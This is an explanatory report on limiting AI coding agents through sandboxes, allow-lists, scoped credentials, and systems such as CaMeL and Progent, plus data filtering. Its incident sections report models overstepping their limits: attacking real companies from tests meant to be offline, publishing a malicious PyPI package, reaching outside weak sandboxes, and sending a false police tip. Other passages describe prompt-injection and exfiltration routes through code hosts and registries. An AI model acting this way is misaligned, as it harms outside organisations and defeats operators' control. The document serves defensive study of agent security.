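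A sandbox applies these limits no matter who sent the request or what reason they gave, so it doesn't have to tell thieves from honest engineers. But it also blocks honest transfers to addresses that aren't on the list. It protects only the people who choose to use one, since an attacker who runs an agent on a private machine can leave the sandbox out.

### The service move inside a sandbox

Suppose the agent moving the booking service works inside this kind of sandbox. Its allow-list includes a code host (where the company stores its source code) and a package registry (a public store of ready-made software). The move fails at first because neither the old server nor the new one is on the list. The engineer adds both, and the agent can finish the job.

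The table shows what the agent could still do if it made a mistake or followed planted instructions, assuming the sandbox itself has no flaws.

| Harmful action | Result in the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Copying the customer data to an unlisted server | Impossible |
| Sending the database credential to an unlisted address | Impossible |
| Deleting the engineer's personal files | Impossible, because they are absent or read-only |
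| Attacking other machines on the company's internal network | Impossible unless they are on the list |
| Uploading the data to a stranger's account on the code host | Possible, because the task needs the code host |
| Sending data out through the package registry | Possible if the registry accepts uploads |
| Erasing the customer data on either server | Possible, because the task needs both servers |

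The code host is a possible way out of the sandbox because all of its customers share one address, and a proxy that checks only the address can't distinguish the company's repository from a stranger's. The list that Davidovich and colleagues used, which they adapted from the default list for the web version of Claude Code, includes three large code hosts, several package registries, and every address under Amazon's main cloud domain, where anyone can rent storage.

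A company can close some of these gaps by keeping its own download-only copy of the package registry, or by using a proxy that inspects the whole request. But an agent that writes code usually has to upload it somewhere, so something must check which repository it goes to. Auto mode checks upload destinations, though this check is only as reliable as its list of trusted repositories.

Butler Lampson described the underlying difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He asked how a customer could give private data to a program that someone else wrote without the program leaking it. The program could write the data to a file for the program's owner to read later, hide information in the bill for its services, or slow the computer down in a pattern that another program could measure. Forbidding the program to call any other program would confine it, but Lampson thought that rule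 impractical.

The code host poses much the same problem for the booking service as the bill. The company can't remove the code host without stopping the work, and an agent can include extra data in an upload that the work requires. Limiting the size of uploads makes it harder to leak a large customer database, but does little to stop an agent from leaking one short credential.

### What the restrictions cost

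Davidovich and colleagues measured the cost of sandboxing on Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks. They tested 12 pairs, each a model with a particular harness, at three levels of restriction:

1. At the open level, the agent was administrator, could write anywhere and had unrestricted network access.
2. At the middle level, it was an ordinary user but otherwise had the same freedom.
3. At the strictest level, it worked in the sandbox described above.

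Each pair attempted all 89 tasks three times at each level, for a total of 9,612 scored runs. At the strictest level, every pair's success rate fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%.

Grok 4.5's success fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most. Claude Sonnet 5's success fell the most, but its cost rose by only 21.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, lost nearly as much success as Sonnet 5, and its cost rose the least. The researchers also swapped the harnesses of Grok 4.5 and Luna to find out whether these differences came from the model or the harness.

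| Model and harness | Success: open | Success: middle | Success: strictest | Cost of 89 tasks: open | Cost: strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 |
| Grok 4.5 in Codex | 76.8% | 65.5% | 62.9% | $61.69 | $122.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Grok Build | 34.5% | 27.3% | 25.5% | $12.85 | $10.26 |

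The results depended on both the model and the harness. Grok 4.5 was the more expensive model in both harnesses, but its success rate fell about twice as much in Codex as in its usual harness. Luna in Grok Build spent less under the strictest policy, though it solved only a quarter of the tasks.

At the strictest level, Grok 4.5 in its usual harness solved about 19 more of the 89 tasks than Luna did in Codex, for an extra $108, or roughly $6 per additional task. An hour of an engineer's time costs much more than that, so Grok 4.5 in its usual harness may still be the better choice for a company with a strict sandbox, even though that pair had the largest rise in cost.

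#### How agents failed

Seven of the 89 tasks had no permitted solution. Six required the agent to write to a protected part of the disk, for example to install a program in a particular system folder. The seventh needed a data file from a website that wasn't on the allow-list. Without these tasks, the success rate falls by 2.4 to 13.5 points instead of 7.1 to 18.3.

On the other 82 tasks, agents mostly kept working until they ran out of time or produced something wrong:

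| Outcome | Open | Middle | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The researchers looked more closely at two tasks by running Luna 100 times on each at both the open and strictest levels. The success rate stayed at 84% in one task and fell from 90% to 29% in the other, but the median cost roughly tripled in both. They attributed 97% of the increase to workarounds, such as rebuilding programming tools from source code when the agent couldn't install them normally. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

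A workaround can also produce a result that nobody else can use. In one task, agents had to install a statistics program and use it to run a calculation. Nearly all of them got the calculation right, but each put the program where only its own script could find it, and all 36 runs failed. An agent might similarly get the booking service running in a private folder where the company's maintenance tools can't find it.

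The type of failure also varied between pairs. Open-weight models in the Terminus-2 harness accounted for most of the additional timeouts, while models in Codex mostly finished in time but gave more wrong solutions. Persistence probably explains part of this difference, but the study can't fully separate the model's effect from the harness's. Interruptions by the AI companies' safety filters explain little of it, since they lowered no pair's score by more than 2.2 points.

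#### Which restrictions hurt

Agents' success on the solvable tasks fell by 7.4 points in total. Removing administrator rights, the only change at the middle level, lowered it by 5.6 points, and adding the allow-list, the read-only disk and tighter control of privileges lowered it by another 1.8. The smaller second drop is good news for companies worried about theft, because the allow-list does the most to stop data from leaving. However, the restrictions overlap and the last step changed several at once, so these results don't cleanly measure the allow-list's own effect.

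The allow-list blocked many requests but rarely made a task impossible. The official solutions needed 30 outside domains, and the list excluded 21 of them. In all but one task, a permitted site had an equivalent file, so a capable agent could still get what it needed. Access to the permitted sites helps honest work, but it also lets an agent bring in a great deal of outside material, including harmful software.

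The drop in success was also predictable from whether a task's official solution still worked in the sandbox. Success fell by only 2 points, which could be chance, on the 50 tasks where the official solution worked unchanged, but by 15.8 points on the 32 tasks that needed a new solution. A company could therefore test a known solution to a typical job in its planned sandbox to learn in advance whether agents are likely to have trouble.

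These results probably overstate how much a well-prepared sandbox would reduce agents' success. Many Terminal-Bench solutions assume administrator rights to install anything, but a company can install the usual tools beforehand. The agents also weren't told about the restrictions in advance, and the study didn't test whether telling them would help. Five of the automatic checks rejected valid work because of incidental details such as where a program was installed. Correcting them raised success on two tasks, so the main figures slightly exaggerate the losses. The study measured only how the restrictions affected task success, not how well they stop attacks.

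### When the sandbox is open by mistake

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a model attacked real organisations from tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic began looking for such incidents after OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models didn't have to break out because their tests had an ordinary internet connection left open, which Anthropic blamed on a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular.

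In every test, the model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company that shared a fictional company's name. The other three incidents involved different models:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the real public registry for the Python language. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.
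- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it failed to abort its task.

The research model's decision to stop was reassuring, but it may have been luck. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same session, it usually continued the attack.

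The Mythos 5 incident shows how a model can use a package registry to get out of a sandbox. An allow-list that included PyPI would not have blocked the registry, but it might have stopped the attack earlier. The model had to open an email account with an outside provider before it could publish anything, and a developer's allow-list probably wouldn't include that provider.

Nobody noticed the open connection for months. Anthropic wrote that checking every path to the internet before the tests, or watching the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed the January incident. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't detected the attacks either.

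By contrast, Davidovich and colleagues tested their sandbox before every run. A program tried each forbidden action, attempted some known ways around the limits and confirmed that permitted actions still worked. If a required check failed, they discarded the sandbox and built a new one. The effort of running such a test is small compared with the damage from a break-in at a real company, but the test can find only the gaps its designers thought to look for.

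Confidence in the isolation had also weakened other protections. Anthropic had turned off the models' cybersecurity filters to measure their full ability, which is safe only if the test is contained. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, which gave them a reason to think real systems were simulated. The prompt also didn't specify which systems they were allowed to attack. In later tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and auto mode would have blocked two.

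Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. That is probably right, since all the targets were on the open internet. But the company also argues that isolation can be only one of several layers of protection, because the model has to behave well when the other layers fail.

#### Tests with deliberate internet access

Some tests need internet access, and a sandbox can't prevent harm on the sites it lets the model reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests.

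Less aggressive tasks caused problems too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, and getting data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and found minimal real-world effects.

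In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and buying things, but not submitting forms. An allow-list that permitted the website would also have permitted the tip, unless the proxy could distinguish reading a page from sending a form.

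Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The precaution is sensible, but it makes the tests less realistic, because a model that never uses a live website in testing may make its first mistake on one while working for a customer.

### How often models reach outside a weak sandbox

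A sandbox with a gap is much safer if the agent doesn't use the gap. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's newest model was less inclined to escape in controlled tests. Pogorelec's article on the same release gives the rates at which three models used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weak sandbox:

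| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is a large improvement, but 3.1% is still too high for a company to rely on the model's restraint. If an agent met 100 similar situations and the outcomes were independent, it would have about a 96% chance of reaching outside the sandbox at least once. Anthropic chose the scenarios to test this behaviour, so ordinary work should present such opportunities less often. However, Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and it may behave differently when it isn't suspicious.

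Results also depend heavily on the scenario. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. These rates therefore don't measure the chance of an attack on a real company, but they show that a model may ignore a limit if nothing enforces it.

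### Fewer prompts and more upkeep

If a sandbox lets the agent change only a copy of the project and contact only a few machines, people don't need to approve most commands. The engineer or an automatic reviewer then judges only the few requests to go beyond those limits, as in OpenAI's internal sample.

The sandbox also limits the damage from an error that every other safeguard misses. If an agent ruins its copy of the booking service's code, the engineer can discard the copy and start again. But the sandbox doesn't protect the live database if the agent has a credential that can erase it, so the sandbox's value also depends on what access the agent brings in.

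Whether a sandbox is worth using depends on the work. On the solvable Terminal-Bench tasks, the strictest policy caused about 74 additional failures per 1,000 attempts. If each takes an engineer an hour to fix, the sandbox has to prevent more than 74 hours of harm per 1,000 jobs to be worthwhile, ignoring the extra computing costs. The loss of one customer database could easily exceed that. The policy would cause far fewer additional failures in work that needs no unusual access, since success on the 50 unaffected tasks hardly changed.

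Someone also has to maintain the sandbox. Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A developer who needs a new code library may have to wait for an administrator to approve its website. An administrator who gets many such requests has good reason to approve a whole cloud provider instead of one storage folder.

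Most of these exceptions are reasonable individually, since each lets somebody finish a job. But they accumulate, and few people have a reason to ask for them to be removed. Once the booking service moves, the old server no longer needs to be on the list. If the company stops renting that server and nobody removes its address, the hosting provider may give the address to another customer, and the sandbox will then let the agent send data to a stranger.

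## Can an agent's permissions be cut to fit its task?

Permission scoping limits an agent's access to what its task needs, whether or not the agent runs in a sandbox. Computer scientists call this rule least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the standard statement in 1975: every program should run with only the privileges it needs to finish its job. *SkillScope* (2026) applies the rule to agents and notes that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. An agent has to copy customer data to move the booking service, but not to correct a spelling mistake on the service's website.

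Organisations rarely limit access to what a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study which found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code host GitHub had more access than they needed. Unused access causes no trouble until somebody misuses it, so few people have a reason to remove it.

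### The confused deputy

Excess permissions are riskier in a program that takes input from several people. Norm Hardy described the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler had permission to write to a protected folder, where it recorded usage statistics. The same folder held the billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and it overwrote the records. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

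Like the compiler, an agent that obeys a planted instruction uses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it. Parkinson and colleagues describe a case in which an instruction in a public GitHub repository reportedly steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories, which the attacker couldn't open, and publishing their contents. One common type of GitHub token gives an agent roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on every repository the user can open. An agent needs only two read-only tools in one repository to summarise a project's open issues, and a token limited to that would have prevented the leak.

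*SudoBench* (2026) tests models for this weakness in a fictional consulting firm, where a fixed list determines which staff may use which client's files. Its results support having software enforce every denial a program can check, rather than relying on the model to refuse. Models also failed on requests the person was entitled to make.

### The rights that the service move needs

The table lists the rights for each step of the booking service's move, along with some that an administrator's account would usually add.

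| Step | Right needed | Rights not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the image | Download one image from the company's store | Replacing images |
| Copy data and settings | Read the service's folder on the old server and write to one folder on the new one | Deleting the originals, reading other services' data |
| Connect to the database | Have the company's credential store pass one credential to the service | Reading that credential or any other |
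| Start the container | Start that image on the new server | Controlling the rest of the server |
| Test the service | Send it one harmless request | Changing or cancelling bookings |

An agent that works under an administrator's account has the rights in both columns. A company can limit it to the rights in the middle column in several ways.

The company can start by giving the agent its own account, separate from the engineer's. Each server can then grant the agent fewer rights than the engineer has, and the logs show which of the two acted. An administrator can also cut off the agent without locking out the engineer. But if the administrator gives the agent's account the same rights as the engineer's, only the record-keeping improves.

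The agent's credentials can also be short-lived and limited to one resource. For the copying step, a credential issuer could create one that allows reading only the booking service's folder and expires after an hour. Someone who stole it the next day would gain nothing, whereas a single stolen developer token gave the criminals in Anthropic's September report control of a whole cloud system. However, what the agent has read stays in its context after the credential expires. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose treating any session that has had access to sensitive data as exposed until the company discards its context.

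A proxy can hold the credential and add it to the agent's requests, so that the agent never sees it. In the service move, the credential store could pass the database password straight to the new container. A planted instruction to send the password to an outside address would then fail, provided the agent can't run commands inside the container to read it. However, the proxy can become a confused deputy. If the agent asks it to delete every booking and the credential permits that, the proxy will pass the request on.

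Finally, the harness can apply rules to single tool calls. A rule might let the agent start a container only from the booking service's image and only on the new server. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also recommends limiting how much data a tool returns. The copying tool could report only whether the copy succeeded, which would keep customer records out of the model's context.

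### CaMeL

CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind, enforces such rules outside the model and tracks where each piece of data came from. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program containing the tool calls. It never reads what the tools return.
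2. A quarantined model reads untrusted material, such as emails and files, and extracts the values that the program asks for. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others carries their labels forward.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and allows or denies the call.

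Suppose the booking service's settings file contains an instruction to send the database credential to an outside address. The privileged model never reads the file, so its program contains no such step. But if the program takes the new server's address from the settings file, an attacker could still redirect the customer data by changing that address. The labels are meant to prevent this by letting a policy require that the address come from the engineer or the company's inventory.

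Labels can also close some of the gaps in a sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email and so permits an email full of stolen data. CaMeL can block that email based on where its contents came from.

#### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, with comparable task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a much greater loss of task performance. They divided AgentDojo's office, messaging, banking and travel tasks among teams of agents, and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and defence. They also extended CaMeL to work with teams, and called this version Multi-CaMeL.

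| Model | Attacks succeeding: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks without attacks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

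CaMeL therefore helps the older models most, while the newest ones resist most of these attacks without it. Suppose one job in 1,000 contains a planted attack, and that attacks succeed 1.5% of the time without CaMeL and never with it. In a million jobs, CaMeL would prevent 15 successful attacks and cause 134,000 more failed jobs, so a successful attack would have to be about 9,000 times as bad as a failed job for CaMeL to be worth using. This comparison is rough because it combines two benchmarks. The attacks also weren't tailored to each model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score doesn't show that it would resist stronger ones.

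The researchers ran CaMeL without policies on data, so they tested only its separation of the plan from untrusted text. Policies would protect against data being redirected but would probably also block some legitimate work.

The few attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL all exploited the boundary between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked the system to email a colleague a summary of job applicants. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent pasted that text into its message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and planned an additional email to an outsider. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data separately.

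#### Planning before seeing the results

Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. A job may therefore fail near the end because the plan left out a step. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. For the service move, it could verify that no path through the plan deletes the old data before the test request succeeds. If it finds such a path, it describes the path to the model, which can repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

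Both systems need a plan that the model can write in advance. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the privileged model had to write code to process results it would never read, so the researchers first added an exact description of each tool's output. Such a description is practical for a calendar, but a shell command can return almost any text. An engineer moving a service often reads an error message before deciding what to do next, which the privileged model is not allowed to do. The losses could well be larger in this kind of work.

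### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent read everything and restricts only its tool calls. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as a permitted recipient. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule and returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can try something else.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice:

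1. At first, the agent may only search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy model proposes adding the rights to read email and post on Slack, and someone must approve them.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The policy model limits posts to that name, which needs no approval.
4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If this fools the policy model into proposing the right to send email, the proposal again needs approval.

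Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Progent adopts a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. A solver, a program that decides questions of formal logic, checks this condition. The agent's rights therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker controls everything the policy model reads after the original request.

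Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. To imitate a careless user, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions in these tests, so the low attack rates did not depend on the guarantee. The first policy, written before the agent had read anything untrusted, alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. With careful human review, no attacks succeeded.

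Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, so an engineer would see far fewer prompts than if every action needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on the policies being correct and complete. The solver can show that a new policy is narrower than the old one, but not that either fits the task.

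#### Authorising one exact operation

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system that sets still tighter limits. OAuth, the usual standard for giving an app access to a web account, can permit an agent to make transfers but can't limit it to transferring $100 to Bob. Under PAuth, each web service works out from the user's request exactly which call it should receive. If a user asks to pay a quarter of their balance at one bank from an account at another, and the balance is $400, the paying bank accepts a transfer of $100 and rejects one of $101. The bank that holds the $400 signs the balance so that the agent can't alter it.

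PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in the researchers' tests and blocked all 634 altered calls. But it requires every service to run a language model. Sharma and colleagues also assume that the request is unambiguous. A request like "Move the booking service to the new server" doesn't specify which files to copy or what to do if the new server lacks a program the service needs.

### Guessing the rights in advance

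Someone has to decide which permissions a task needs before the agent has found out what the task involves. If the booking service turns out to depend on an old image-processing program, the agent has to stop and ask for permission to install it. An engineer who grants broad permissions at the start avoids this interruption but gives up much of the protection.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured this tradeoff on 600 requests, 100 of them reserved for testing, in an invented company with 15 kinds of permission. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of all access, necessary and unnecessary, weighted by risk. Adding a small model that predicted each task's needs raised that to 84.4%, but the model denied at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%, though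 it granted unnecessary permissions more often. Neither met the 10% limit that Noyan had set in advance for real use.

Command-line work is harder to predict. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) asked models to write file permissions for 120 realistic terminal tasks. Leading models often left out permissions that the task required and granted sensitive ones that it didn't. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake. Results improved when the model first simulated the task to list everything it might need and then reviewed each item. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for the overly strict models and made attacks less successful on all the models.

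Sometimes a task has no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, looked for the smallest sufficient grant for each task in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. To read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data service, an agent could receive either of two grants. One covers 286 operations in 10 services and allows changes to data. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. Neither contains the other, so the choice depends on whether the company worries more about damage or disclosure. Xu found this problem in 3.2% of Google tasks and about 30% to 33% of Microsoft tasks. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the rates in real work may differ.

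A model that writes the policy still has to judge what the user wants, which permission rules were supposed to make unnecessary. It can misread a request to "clean up", just as auto mode's checker did. It also grants a thief the same permissions as an honest engineer who words the request the same way. It has an advantage over a checker, though, because it can write the first policy before any planted text reaches it.

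Agents could also ask for fewer permissions. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that many models pick a powerful tool when a weaker one would do, or switch to a powerful one after a temporary failure. According to Parkinson and colleagues, 6 of the 11 agents in that study did so in more than 30% of scenarios. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that labelling each tool with its level of privilege reduced premature use of powerful tools in every model where this was a measurable problem. Irrelevant labels in the same format did not help. Privilege labels are easy to add, but they rely on the agent's cooperation.

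Parkinson and colleagues propose making rights elastic. An agent would start with few rights and could borrow more for a limited time, drawing on a budget that refills. Some combinations would be forbidden regardless of the budget. For example, a single session could not combine untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that can change or send things. Moving the booking service already involves the last two, so the agent could not look up an error message on the public web in the same session. The researchers haven't tested the idea, and engineers may find that rule hard to work under.

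### Permission to run a script

Each tool in AgentDojo has a narrow purpose, such as sending money, but a coding agent's main tool runs whatever command it receives. A rule that permits any Python script therefore permits nearly everything the agent's account can do.

Many users grant that permission. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. It also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed a script interpreter such as Python, which it considers practically equivalent. Anthropic doesn't specify whether those two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules, so the share of active users who had allowed nearly anything could be about 48% or about 24%.

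The share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anthropic published these numbers to argue for auto mode, which ignores such broad rules, but they are consistent with how readily people approve individual prompts. A user who has approved the same harmless script 20 times has an understandable reason to write a rule that stops the prompts.

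Agents also make the mistake of choosing broader permissions than a task needs. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full control of the whole cloud account. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

Limited credentials work better than command rules when an agent can run scripts. A script with a credential for one folder can't read another, because the server checks the credential whichever command sent it. A company that expects its engineers to allow scripts should therefore focus on accounts and credentials.

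### Microsoft's plan to narrow rights during the work

A company can withdraw rights when an agent behaves oddly, instead of predicting at the start every right it will need. Microsoft announced a product for this in October 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions*, reports that its Guardian Agents will watch other agents, explain changes in risk to security staff, and recommend or apply restrictions. People will keep control of objectives and consequential decisions.

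The plan depends on knowing which agents exist. Microsoft is extending its detection tools to 60 types of agent on employees' computers, including Claude Code and Codex. It is also giving agents identities separate from their users'. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compares advanced models to insiders, who may make mistakes or come under someone else's control without being malicious.

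Microsoft still has to recognise when an agent has strayed, which is the same problem that session monitors have, but narrowing rights makes a false alarm less harmful. If one alarm in 100 is real and each false alarm ends a session and wastes an hour, acting on alarms is worthwhile only when responding to a real one prevents more than 99 hours of harm. If each false alarm instead removes one right for five minutes until an engineer restores it, the threshold falls to about eight hours. However, an agent that loses access to the new server halfway through the copy may leave the booking service broken. The announcement gives no test results, so nobody outside Microsoft can yet tell how often such failures would happen.

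### Whom the limits protect

Permission scoping protects the owner of a system from agents working on it. CaMeL and Progent treat the user's request as trustworthy, which is reasonable for an engineer who wants protection from planted instructions. But an attacker who runs an agent from a private account sets its permissions and will grant whatever the attack needs.

The person using an agent sometimes doesn't own the systems it acts on. An employee who plans to leave with the customer data may control the agent, but the company controls the servers. If the agent's credential lets it write only to listed servers and the employee can't change the list, the agent can't copy the data to an unlisted server, whatever the employee tells it. This protection disappears if the same employee administers the system that issues credentials.

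Limiting an agent's permissions protects outsiders when the owner is honest and the agent makes a mistake. In Anthropic's accidental break-in, a rule that let the model contact only the practice target would have protected the real company. When the agent's owner is an attacker, the owner's settings don't protect the target, who has to rely on their server's own access controls. Least privilege helps there too. GTG-1002 collected credentials inside its victims' networks and tried them on other systems, and it could have done much less with a credential that opened only one folder for an hour.

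## Can the dangerous skill be left out of the model?

An attacker who runs an agent can choose its permissions and run it without a sandbox, but can't easily give it a skill that its model lacks. If a model didn't know how to break into computers, its developer would have less need to work out who was asking. Developers have two main ways to produce such a model. Data filtering removes material on a subject before the model trains on it, while unlearning is further training that tries to erase a subject the model has already learned.

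### How the two methods work

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch without material related to biological weapons. They built a filter with two stages:

1. A program searches each document for specialised terms and keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them. About 92% of the main training data passes at this point.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that are about the dangerous subject.

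For the main training data, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had caught, about 8% of the total. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subject and did as well as an unfiltered model on everything else the researchers measured. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, even with the classifier.

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so the developer doesn't have to train a new one. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with a method called circuit breaking, which trains small additions to the model. The additions keep the model's internal activity the same on harmless text and scramble it on text about the dangerous subject. But such methods may leave the original knowledge in the weights, where further training can bring it back.

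### Why specialised knowledge is easier to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training data. It seems to work less well on general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to go along with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds filtering more effective for whole domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

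Some of the clearest examples of leaving a skill out come from biology. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of protein sequences with and without viral proteins. Larger models normally predict the effects of mutations better. The filtered models got 99% of that improvement for ordinary proteins but only 36% for viral ones. The researchers could separate the two abilities because public databases label viral proteins, and because training on other proteins only partly made up for leaving the viral ones out.

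Nobody could filter out only the dangerous instructions for copying files or starting containers, because the same instructions appear in manuals, installation guides, forum answers and the scripts that come with software projects. A word list that caught "copy", "server" and "password" would remove much of the material a model needs to learn programming. The same documents teach both thieves and engineers how to move a service. If a developer did remove the skill, the model could no longer move the booking service for anyone.

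An agent can also look up what its model doesn't know. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the filtered subject and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason. Similarly, an agent that had never seen a particular container program could read its manual. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model. That is less reassuring when the model runs as an agent, because the agent can also carry out the work the passage describes.

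### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried removing hacking material from the training of a leading coding model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its announcement on the Kimi blog describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a model practises tasks after its basic training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in an intermediate stage of training and to security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both from the released version's training and kept the general coding tasks.

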